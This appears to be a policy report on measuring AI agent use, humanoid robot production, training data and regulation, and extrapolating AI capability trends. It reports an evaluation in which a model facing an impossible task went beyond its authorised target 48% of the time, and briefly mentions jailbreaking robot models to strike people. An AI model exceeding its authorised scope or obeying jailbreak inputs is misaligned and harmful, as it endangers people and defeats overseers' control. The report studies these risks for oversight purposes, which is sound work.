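Near misses are worth tracking because capability tests usually measure whether an agent can do what testers ask, not what it does when nobody asks or when the task is impossible. Testing one agent at a time would also have missed what happened when about 1,200 agents could exchange messages. A near miss also shows whether an organisation's barriers hold and whether its staff notice in time, which no score for the model can show.

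A developer can turn such an event into a repeatable test. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards used in the public product, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The improvement is large, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it and published the result to promote Astra. The strength of a 0% result also depends on the number of runs. No failures in 100 independent runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which could still mean many incidents across millions of customer runs. A test based on last July's incident may also miss a different kind of incident, so an outside institute should vary the situation and keep its versions secret.

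### How widely and how independently people use agents

Officials need figures on use to calculate incident rates, but few are public. OpenAI's are among the most detailed, though they cover only its own researchers. In October, the median researcher used agent work worth $2,400 a day at customer prices, up from $1,500 in September. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from $11,000 to $23,000. Because median use rose by 60%, a 60% rise in incidents among these researchers might not have meant a higher rate for a given amount of use.

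The heaviest users run nearly ten times as much agent work as the median researcher. Fortune (2026) describes a similar split in September, when a few users seemed comfortable running many agents and most used them sparingly and hesitantly. An average for a whole company or country would not show this gap. Incidents may be concentrated among heavy users, who have less time to supervise each agent.

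OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep their agents for three months. In a separate question, the median was 40% of the team's staff. These trades were hypothetical and the researchers build the technology, so their answers are weak evidence of its value to a tax office.

Measures of agents' independence are easy to confuse. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If agents completed 60 out of 100 such tasks, they would have done fewer than 30 without help. The November success rates are the share of all attempted tasks that agents completed without help, so the two reports can't be compared to find a trend. A count of interventions also doesn't distinguish correcting a serious error from approving a routine step.

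Counting agents is a poor way to track them. One person can start hundreds for a few minutes, and people were behind much of the activity of the million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A statistics office would learn more from the hours agents work, the share of their actions that a person approves beforehand, and the share of agents that can spend money, alter records or contact outsiders. It could start with government departments, which can require access to agents' logs in their contracts with suppliers.

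## Tracking embodied robots

Officials can learn a lot about a software agent from its logs. For a robot, the model's record shows only part of how useful the machine is, because that also depends on whether its joints are worn, the floor is slippery and a safety inspector has approved it.

### How a robot model produces movement

Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes this as control by next-token prediction, the method language models use to produce text.

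Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, is a simple example of a model that controls a robot. When someone tells the robot to put a cup in a drawer, software cuts the camera image into small patches, which the network processes together with the words. The network produces a short string of whole numbers from 0 to 255. Three set how far the gripper moves in each direction, three set how far it turns, and one sets how far it opens. If the sideways range is 10 centimetres, each whole-number step is about 0.4 millimetres. A controller converts the string into motor commands, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats up to a few times a second. Later models, such as π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, predict a short stretch of smooth movement at a time and can send 50 commands a second.

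Engineers train such models mostly on recordings of people steering robots by remote control. Training adjusts the network until its output matches what the operator did in each situation. But a robot that drifts two centimetres off course may encounter a scene that no recording contains, which is likely to make its next movement worse. The recordings therefore have to include recoveries from small errors.

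Training on pictures and text from the internet can help robots handle unfamiliar situations. RT-2, which had this training, succeeded in 62% of trials in such situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which did not. However, RT-2's developers found that it had learned no new movements from the internet, only new ways to use the movements in its robot recordings.

### The estimate of 10 million hours

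The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology estimates that a general robot model needs about 10 million hours of real training data. Only 100,000 to 1 million hours of high-quality data, or 1% to 10% of that estimate, exist worldwide, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s data regulator plans standards for embodied AI* (2026).

Global Times' *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (2026) reports that the broker GF Securities also estimates that at least 10 million hours of data are needed, and that less than 5% of that has been collected. Gasgoo's *Embodied Intelligence Data, How Long Until Supply Is Sufficient?* (2026) compares 500,000 hours collected with 10 million needed and puts the gap at more than 99%, though its own figures make it 95%. These sources may agree on such a round number only because they are repeating the same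 estimate. Gasgoo's *Embodied AI Faces More Than Just a Data Shortage* (2026) reports that a threshold of 100 million hours also circulates in the industry.

If 10 million hours of data were enough, China could probably collect them within a few years. At a centre in Wuhan, 70 trainers working eight-hour shifts with 46 robots produce about 100 usable hours of data a day, according to Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026). Over 300 working days a year, that comes to 30,000 hours. China had more than 70 training sites by the end of June 2026. If 70 sites each matched the Wuhan centre's output, they would produce 2.1 million hours a year and reach 10 million in between four and five years.

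The cost is manageable for a large state. Soha's *Trung Quốc đang đào tạo hàng nghìn robot*, a Vietnamese report that draws on *The Economist*, reports a cost of up to 500 to 700 yuan per hour of data. At that price, the missing hours would cost 4.5 to 6.9 billion yuan, or roughly $0.7 billion to $1 billion. The Standard's *China’s embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data* (2026) reports that companies also pay people about 20 yuan an hour to wear sensors while they tighten screws or fold clothes. This is much cheaper, but engineers still have to translate the movements of a human hand into those of a robot hand.

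The number of hours may be the wrong measure, though. In Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026), robot makers said that the data they buy is inconsistent in quality and that collection sites lack the complexity of real factories. A count of hours gives the thousandth recording of the same towel as much weight as the first recording in an unfamiliar kitchen. Officials should treat 10 million hours as a guess at the order of magnitude. They could learn more by asking developers how much more often a model succeeds at unfamiliar tasks after training on ten times as much data.

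### Robots built and robots at work

China's industry ministry reported that the country had produced more than 40,000 humanoid robots by the end of June 2026 and expects more than 100,000 for the year (Zhang, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*, 2026). A Chinese industry group also counted more than 40,000, but as shipments (China Economic Net, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). Other counts for the same six months were much lower. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares several of them, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives the count by the market research firm IDC.

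| Who counted | Humanoids in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese industry ministry | Over 40,000 produced in China |
| Chinese industry group | Over 40,000 shipped by China |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 shipped by Chinese companies |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 shipped worldwide |
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 shipped worldwide |

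The difference between building and selling a robot probably explains little of this disagreement. In 2025 the manufacturer Unitree built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, so sales were only 9% below production. The research firms may be defining humanoids differently, for instance on whether to include robots on wheels. Their counts differ even for a single company. IDC put Unitree's shipments in the first half of 2026 at roughly 5,000, Smart Analytics at 5,900 and Counterpoint at more than 7,000.

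Forecasts differ just as much. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 humanoid robots to be shipped worldwide in 2026, half of what the ministry expects China alone to produce, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). In April IDC (2026) forecast shipments of more than 510,000 in 2030, and by the end of September it had raised this to more than 750,000.

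None of these figures shows how many robots do useful work. IDC found that about 69% of shipments went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres. Smart Analytics says that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Both could be right if Smart Analytics's commercial category includes robots that greet shoppers or robots that companies buy to record training data.

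Zhu Kai, who runs a large training centre in Beijing, told reporters that China had shipped 23,000 humanoids in the first half of the year and that fewer than 5% of them, or at most 1,150, could do practical tasks on a production line. Zhu's centre sells training data, so he has an interest in saying this, but manufacturers also report modest results. Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* reports UBTech's estimate that its Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker, and its target of 80% by 2027. The chief executive of Aitu, which makes robots for clothing factories, estimated 20% to 30% in 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Its reporter asked several manufacturers for permission to watch their humanoids at work, but all declined, most often because the robots were back in the laboratory for adjustment.

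Some factory trials have gone better. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), Aitu claims a 97% success rate at separating pieces of one kind of fabric. At 200 pieces an hour, somebody would have to deal with six failures every hour. Another company says its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. If the tasks were independent, that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.13%, or three errors a shift, which many factories could tolerate. But the companies chose the tasks and reported the results themselves, and an Aitu manager told Xinhua that humanoids still can't run an entire production flow without people.

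The government's target suggests how far use lags behind production. In June the industry ministry and the regulator of state companies launched a programme to build the capacity to deploy about 10,000 robots in real workplaces by the end of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). That is about a tenth of the year's expected production.

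### A small set of robot indicators

| Indicator | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Units in regular use | Robots that do paid work for at least, say, 20 hours a week, alongside units produced | Sales include robots for shows and for recording data |
| Hours between failures | Operating hours divided by the number of times a person had to step in | Companies may leave out brief or remote help |
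| Success on unfamiliar tasks | Trials in rooms and with objects the robot has never met | Developers may have trained on something very similar |
| Price | Price of the same model each year, and cost per hour of work | The average falls when buyers choose smaller robots |
| Training sites | Usable hours, and the number of different tasks and places | A count of sites doesn't show the quality of the data |
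| Injuries | Injuries and near misses per million operating hours | Employers may record them as ordinary accidents |

How long a robot runs between failures largely determines whether it saves any labour. Suppose a warehouse runs 100 robots, each robot needs help once every eight hours, and each rescue takes 15 minutes. The warehouse needs about three people working full-time on rescues. If the robots run for 80 hours between failures, one person can handle all the rescues and have most of the day free.

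IDC's average price fell from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year, but price means little without reliability. For example, a hypothetical $30,000 robot that works 4,000 hours a year for three years at 40% of a person's speed does what a person would do in 4,800 hours. Each of those hours of human work costs $6.25 before repairs, electricity and supervision, or $18.75 if the robot's joints wear out after one year. Cost also depends on where the parts come from. Morgan Stanley estimated that in 2025 a set of actuators, the motorised joints of a humanoid, cost about $22,000 from China and $58,000 on average from elsewhere, according to UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026).

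Even training sites are hard to count. The Business Times' *From folding clothes to factory work* (2026) reports that the consultancy Interact Analysis found 64 in operation at the end of April, while *The Economist*'s figure is 53.

Public robot benchmarks show the same gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which several models have scored above 95%. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that scores fell from 95% to below 30% when researchers made modest changes to the camera position or the robot's starting position. A model may therefore have learned the test scenes more than the tasks. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which simulated 50 longer household chores, the winning team scored 26%, including credit for partly finished chores. On Table30, a set of 30 tabletop tasks for real robots, the leading model in January 2026 completed the task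 in about half of its attempts. Newer models have probably passed these scores, so a monitoring unit should rerun the tests instead of quoting old results, and change some of the objects and rooms each time.

### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars are also robots that have to act safely among people, and many companies and officials made public forecasts about them between 2015 and 2020.

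| Who made the forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2016 | A car without a steering wheel in ride-hailing service by 2021 | Ford stopped funding its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
| Philip Hammond, British finance minister, 2017 | Fully driverless cars on British roads by 2021 | Parliament passed a law to allow them in 2024 and ministers planned to apply it fully in late 2027 |
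| Elon Musk, head of Tesla, 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in 2025, with a safety monitor in each car |

Forecasting was better than a list of famous failures suggests. In January 2017 Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said that nobody in the industry was close to a car that could drive itself everywhere. Driverless cars did eventually arrive. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless ride service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, more than eleven years after Google began the project, and gave about 14 million rides in 2025. A transport ministry that dismissed driverless cars altogether would have been as badly prepared as one that believed Musk's predictions.

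The forecasts failed partly because a car that handles 99% of situations looks finished in a demonstration but is far too dangerous to run without a driver. The remaining situations are rare and varied, so engineers must test cars over a huge number of miles to find them. Accidents can also set an industry back. In October 2023 a car from General Motors' Cruise division dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

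Proving that a robot is safe takes even longer than making it safe. If a robot causes no serious injuries in N hours, officials can be 95% confident that its true injury rate is below about 3/N per hour. To show that humanoids cause less than one serious injury per million hours, a company needs about three million hours without one. A thousand robots that each work 2,000 hours a year would take 18 months to reach that total. A major change to the model or the hardware could force the company to restart the count.

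Humanoids have some advantages over cars. A factory can fence them off, slow them down and give them one task, so they can do useful work there long before they can work safely among strangers. But driving is largely one task on roads with common rules, whereas a household robot would face thousands of tasks in homes that are all run differently. A car can also stop safely by braking, while a two-legged robot usually falls over if someone cuts its power, which makes an ordinary emergency stop hazardous. The standards body ISO has been working on a separate standard for robots that have to balance.

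This record is a reason to forecast humanoids separately for each setting, and to give much less weight to dates from people selling them. A ministry could ask whether at least 50,000 humanoids will each do 1,000 hours of paid work during 2029, excluding shows, research and data collection. If it asked about shipments instead, the answer could be yes even if most of the robots were standing in showrooms.

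### What could go wrong

Perlo and colleagues divide the risks of embodied AI into physical, informational, economic and social. Physical harm may be deliberate or accidental. Robots that run on language models are also vulnerable to jailbreaks, inputs that get round a model's safeguards, which an attacker could use to make a robot run into people. Accidents can come from a faulty part or from a lack of common sense, as when a robot puts a full glass on a tilted table. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, use the term "embodiment gain" for what a model can do once it has sensors and motors. An error that produces a false statement in a chat window may produce a dangerous movement in a robot, so testing the model alone can miss the danger.

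The informational risks are loss of privacy and the spread of false information, and robots already on sale provide evidence of such risks. The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that in early 2026 a researcher gained access to the camera feeds, microphones and floor plans of thousands of household robots. Other researchers found flaws in several Unitree models that gave them full control of a robot and could let an attack spread to nearby robots over Bluetooth.

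The economic risks include lost jobs, greater inequality and the concentration of power among robot owners. The social risks include discrimination, unhealthy attachment to robots and uncertainty about who is liable, for instance when a robotic surgeon removes a healthy organ. Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that many of these risks extend those of AI without a body. Their taxonomy is useful as a checklist but doesn't rank the dangers. It includes both security flaws that researchers have demonstrated and a robot-assisted coup, for which there is no comparable evidence.

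In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) argues that the main danger is the delay between the spread of robots and an effective public response. He divides this delay into an observational lag, before officials can see what robots are doing; an institutional lag, before they act; and a distributive lag, before help reaches the people who lose out. In a warehouse, for example, robots may take over moving goods while people still pick and pack them. Employment figures stay the same because everyone keeps their job, even if hours and wages fall.

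Liu ranks this lag above job losses and accidents because it determines whether governments can catch either in time. That makes it more a cause of harm than a separate risk, so the ranking is hard to test. He also concedes that data on the use of general-purpose robots are limited, and that capital costs, safety certification and the need to redesign workplaces may slow their spread. Driverless cars spread slowly enough to give governments years of extra time. Still, the production figures support his point about observation. If counts for the same six months differ by a factor of two, no labour ministry can know how many robots are replacing human work.

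### China's early rules

China is writing rules while most of its humanoids are still in laboratories and on stages. In August 2026 the industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028. The standards would cover how to test and grade a robot's abilities, what it must withstand in a factory, and how to give each robot a unique identifier. If production stays at 100,000 a year, Chinese factories will build another 200,000 humanoids in 2027 and 2028. Manufacturers may be able to update these robots' software to meet later standards, but not their joints or frames.

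China's science ministry issued ethics guidelines for research and development on 30 November. Robots must carry a visible sign that they are robots, and people must be able to pause, adjust or shut them down, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). Global Times adds that developers of highly autonomous robots must specify when a person has to confirm an action. This requirement is much easier to check than a general promise of human control.

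On 2 December the industry ministry asked for comments on a proposal to develop a mandatory ethics standard. Robots would have to identify themselves as robots whenever they are on, carry a tamper-proof identifier and obtain explicit consent before intimate contact, according to Global Times (2026). The standard would also forbid them to encourage emotional dependence, a problem already familiar from chatbots. The Chinese editorial *人形机器人需要全生命周期的严规管控* (李, 2026) explains that the ministry put eight other mandatory standards out for comment at the same time, including standards for electrical and mechanical safety.

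These are proposals to write standards, so manufacturers have no new duty yet. By Liu's definition, a preliminary consultation doesn't end a governance lag. The industry ministry is also promoting the robots it proposes to regulate, and common standards help manufacturers sell them. The rules could still be strong, but outsiders should judge them by how strictly the ministry enforces them. Liu notes that China's standards work doesn't itself provide regular reports on where robots are in use or how they change work. The unique identifiers could provide some of this information if owners had to register their robots and report operating hours.

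The export rules will take effect much sooner. The commerce ministry announced them on 30 November, and exporters will need licences from 29 December. A legged robot may need a licence if, for example, it can move at 20 kilometres an hour, travel 15 kilometres or jump 60 centimetres, according to Rediff's *China Imposes Export Controls On Walking Robots* (2026). The controls also cover certain joints, software and technologies. UNN's *China is introducing export controls on certain robots* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reports that humanoids are largely exempt unless they can be assembled into another type of robot that the rules cover. But UA.News' *China to impose export controls on some robots* says that the software controls apply to all legged robots. The ministry says it is concerned about military uses such as reconnaissance. The rules don't make warehouse workers in China safer, but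 they could cut off parts and software that foreign robot makers depend on.

### The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom

The EU relies on general laws. Its Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers robots as machines, while the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in products start on 2 August 2028. For about 18 months, a company can sell a humanoid that must meet the new machinery rules but not the AI Act's high-risk duties. Perlo and colleagues find the overlap between the two laws confusing. But general laws also cover robots on wheels or with four arms, which a standard for humanoids might miss. The EU also regulates who may use the data that connected machines generate, but ChinaTechNews points out that the EU has no public programme to produce such data.

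The United States has regulated robots mainly by where they are made. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), citing national security, barred new foreign-made models of mobile robots from receiving the approval they need to be sold. The ban covers ordinary robot vacuum cleaners as well as humanoids and robot dogs, according to National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). Companies can still sell models that already have approval, and can apply for exceptions. The decision responded to real security flaws, but an American robot with the same flaws could stay on sale, and the ban doesn't address falls or collisions.

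The United Kingdom has no law specifically for humanoids. It relies on product-safety rules for machinery and on employers' general duty to protect their workers, which apply to humanoids as they do to forklifts. It did pass a law specifically for driverless cars, seven years after Hammond's forecast. The delay did less harm than it might have because driverless cars arrived slowly. Perlo and colleagues consider existing rules for industrial robots and self-driving vehicles insufficient in all three jurisdictions, and recommend mandatory testing and certification, and clearer rules on liability.

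Car regulators already collect data that officials can use to calculate a crash rate for automated driving. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving, and California has required companies that test such cars to report how far they drive. A labour ministry could similarly ask employers that use humanoids to report operating hours, injuries and near misses by robot model and software version. Employers could start reporting at little cost while only a few thousand robots are in regular use.

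## Extending measured trends into the future

Once a ministry has several comparable readings of an indicator, such as robots' hours between failures or agents' time horizons, it can estimate how fast the indicator is growing and project its future values. The calculation takes minutes, but choosing which readings to use is harder. For the time horizon, that choice alone can change a one-year projection from 44 hours to 209.

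### Fitting the trend

The method suits an indicator that has no ceiling and that testers have measured in much the same way throughout. If a time horizon h grows exponentially, then

log₂(h) = a + t/D

where t is the release date in days, D is the doubling time and a is the level at the start. Plotted this way, the readings should lie near a straight line, and an ordinary regression finds the line that fits best. Analysts usually include only models that set a record when they came out, because they want to know what the best system can do.

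Here are four record-setting models of 2025, with the horizons that METR published in January 2026:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 16 April | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 320 minutes |

A line fitted to all four models gives a doubling time of about 120 days. Without Claude 3.7 Sonnet it is 158 days, and without Opus 4.5 it is 95. Those doubling times imply fivefold and fourteenfold growth in a year, so four models are far too few to estimate the trend reliably. Analysts should always repeat the fit with each model left out in turn.

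A longer series gives a steadier estimate, but it may include years when progress had different causes. METR's doubling time is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. A change around 2024 is plausible because developers then began training models to reason at length. But an analyst who picks a starting date because the line gets steeper there will be too confident in the steeper line, so it is safer to report all three doubling times.

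The estimated doubling time also depends on the tasks. When METR replaced its task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although no model had changed. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. ErnestScribbler's re-analysis otherwise found the doubling time robust, but he couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers. If it did, those tasks look shorter than they are, and the true growth was faster than estimated.

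Using an exponential curve is an assumption. METR found that it fitted the data on models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, because growth hasn't yet slowed and small differences in the data would greatly change the ceiling where the curve flattens. These are good reasons not to forecast a particular ceiling, but they don't rule one out.

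### One year on from February 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. For each doubling time, the table shows the horizon the best model would have a year later and when the horizon would reach 160 hours, roughly a working month.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in February 2027 | 160 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 44 hours | February 2028 |
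| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 83 hours | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days (88.6 before rounding) | 17.4 times | 209 hours | January 2027 |

Each of these figures needs a range. For the trend since 2023, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which gives a forecast of 58 to 128 hours. The starting point is much less certain. Its 95% interval is 5.3 to 66 hours, which becomes 37 to 457 hours at the same growth rate. But the error in the doubling time compounds, and after a little more than three years it would matter as much as the error in the starting point.

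The 12-hour estimate also depends on METR's statistical choices. In March METR (2026) reported that leaving out tasks whose details are public would cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would lower the 83-hour projection to 50 hours. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the model's results had improved. This happens because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

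METR could not have confirmed any of the three projections with the tasks it was using when it made these estimates, because none of those tasks was longer than 30 hours. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November make a check possible in principle, but it can only be as accurate as the estimates of how long those tasks take. In METR's earlier set, 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Averaging over many tasks reduces this error, unless the estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction. By February 2027 METR may be able to distinguish 44 hours from 209, but probably not from 83.

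### How quickly an official estimate can change

In November 2025 Britain's AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. A department planning a year ahead would have expected the length to multiply by 2.8 using the November estimate and by 5.9 using the February one.

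Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did substantially better than either trend had implied, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The February estimate had stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. That test shows whether a trend depends on a single past model, but it can't show whether the next model will follow the trend.

AISI doesn't know whether the two models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. AISI also applied its method to METR's software tasks and found a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The two sets of results agree, which makes rapid growth more credible, but they aren't fully independent because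 both organisations test many of the same models on related skills.

### What could break the trend

Sarma and colleagues warn that extrapolation assumes a trend will continue and so can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. A forecaster can still list the factors that have kept the trend going and watch for changes in them.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. That growth needs chips, electricity and money. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI companies fund research largely with investors' money rather than revenue, so a fall in stock-market confidence could slow progress before any technical limit does. Data could run short too. Some researchers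 believe that much of the apparent improvement in algorithms comes from better training data, and companies can filter the internet for good text only once.

A pause is the easiest break in the trend to include in the calculation. If developers stopped improving their models for three months of the year after February 2026, the projection would fall from 83 hours to about 51. If they paused only releases, the effect on a public chart would be the same, but progress would continue inside the companies.

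All of these would slow the trend. AI that speeds up AI research would steepen it, and people disagree most about how large that effect would be.

### The case for a slowdown

Toby Ord, who studied whether agents fail at a constant rate, argues that recent gains came from kinds of scaling that companies can't cheaply repeat. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. If this uses 1% as much compute as the rest of training, a company can increase it a hundredfold and only double its total training bill. But the two parts are then equal, so a further tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. The other is letting models reason for longer, which raises the cost of every use. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

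His arithmetic is sound, but it implies a slowdown only if companies find no other source of gains. OpenAI's perplexity figures suggest that pretraining improved unusually fast in 2026, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration.

AI's contribution to research may also have diminishing returns. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the lower branches. The robot quickly picks the apples within reach, but picking more requires a taller robot.

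METR tested AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. By METR's very uncertain estimate, each further 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, worth around $2,500. METR then gave six AI models the record program from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each to spend. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. The program was already optimised, so few easy improvements were left, and newer models may do better.

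### The case for acceleration

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects successive doublings in the length of tasks that agents can complete to take less time. One argument is that an agent able to manage a month-long project may need few new skills for a two-month one. Another is that better agents help build their successors.

Even a gradual shortening of the doubling time has large effects. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before. After a year the horizon is 13 times as long, compared with eight times if every doubling takes four months. After two years it is about 18,000 times as long, compared with 64. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 27 months, so the pattern would have to break before then. METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so officials couldn't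 reliably tell 13 from eight after the first year, while they still had time to prepare.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* bases its case on the company's own experience. Its staff moved from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite two of Anthropic's figures. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and in April Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The second figure is more interesting because more code isn't necessarily more progress, but both figures come from the company that sells the model.

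METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is stronger evidence, and it surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. According to The Indian Express, METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. But Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR looked for them.

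Naam objects that such forecasts have already proved wrong. On OpenAI's real research tasks, the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart implied. This is evidence against the claim that AI will soon do all of a researcher's job, but weaker evidence against faster progress on benchmarks, since agents could make that progress while still failing at much of the daily work.

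### Feedback that fades

Cunningham and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which more research makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms produce better models, and better models do more research. They ask how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding staff and chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

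In their data, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume the two rise in proportion. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 ECI points. To keep the loop going, those 6.5 points must raise research effort 2.7-fold, or about 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point a model gains has actually raised engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% a point, compounded.

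Feedback below the threshold can still matter a great deal. At 9%, when 15% is required, each improvement leads to a second about 60% as large, then a third about 36% as large as the first, and so on. Together they total 2.5 times the original improvement. METR's doubling at Anthropic is therefore consistent with a loop that would fade if investment stopped growing.

The conclusion is fragile, though, and Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough. They use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold growth. With tenfold growth, their formula gives a threshold of about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The threshold would instead rise if total research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, because each unit of effort would then achieve less. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on AI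 coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a July note on the work, METR (2026) said it could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

The 9% figure is also an average over more than a year, so the current value may be higher. Staff at Anthropic reported twice the productivity gain with the best internal model that they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If their research effort doubled and the two models are less than about five ECI points apart, the loop would pass the 15% threshold. However, self-reports can't establish that research effort doubled, and research needs more than staff time.

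A self-sustaining loop might still stay limited to a few kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to begin with work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. A security ministry might then face much better hacking agents while a labour ministry saw little change in most offices.

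### What to look for in 2027

Officials can't tell from the speed of progress alone whether AI self-improvement is compounding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement somewhat as epidemiologists model an infection, with a reproduction number that is above one when improvements grow from one generation of models to the next. In this model, the number can pass one before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be rapid while the number is still below one. Officials therefore need to track what companies put into research as well as what the research produces.

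| Expectation | What would favour it in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Slowdown | On the same tasks, the doubling time rises above seven months across at least three record-setting models from two or more developers, while the cost of each success goes up |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Doublings keep getting shorter, even at a company that is adding few chips or staff |
| Feedback that fades | Progress stays faster than in 2024 but at a steady pace, and slows when growth in chips and staff slows |

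A shortage of chips or a long pause in hiring would help distinguish between the last two rows, but a government can't count on either happening. It could instead ask developers for the data. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how much compute they have used to train models since 2024, and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents. There is no public data on what companies spend running AI for research.

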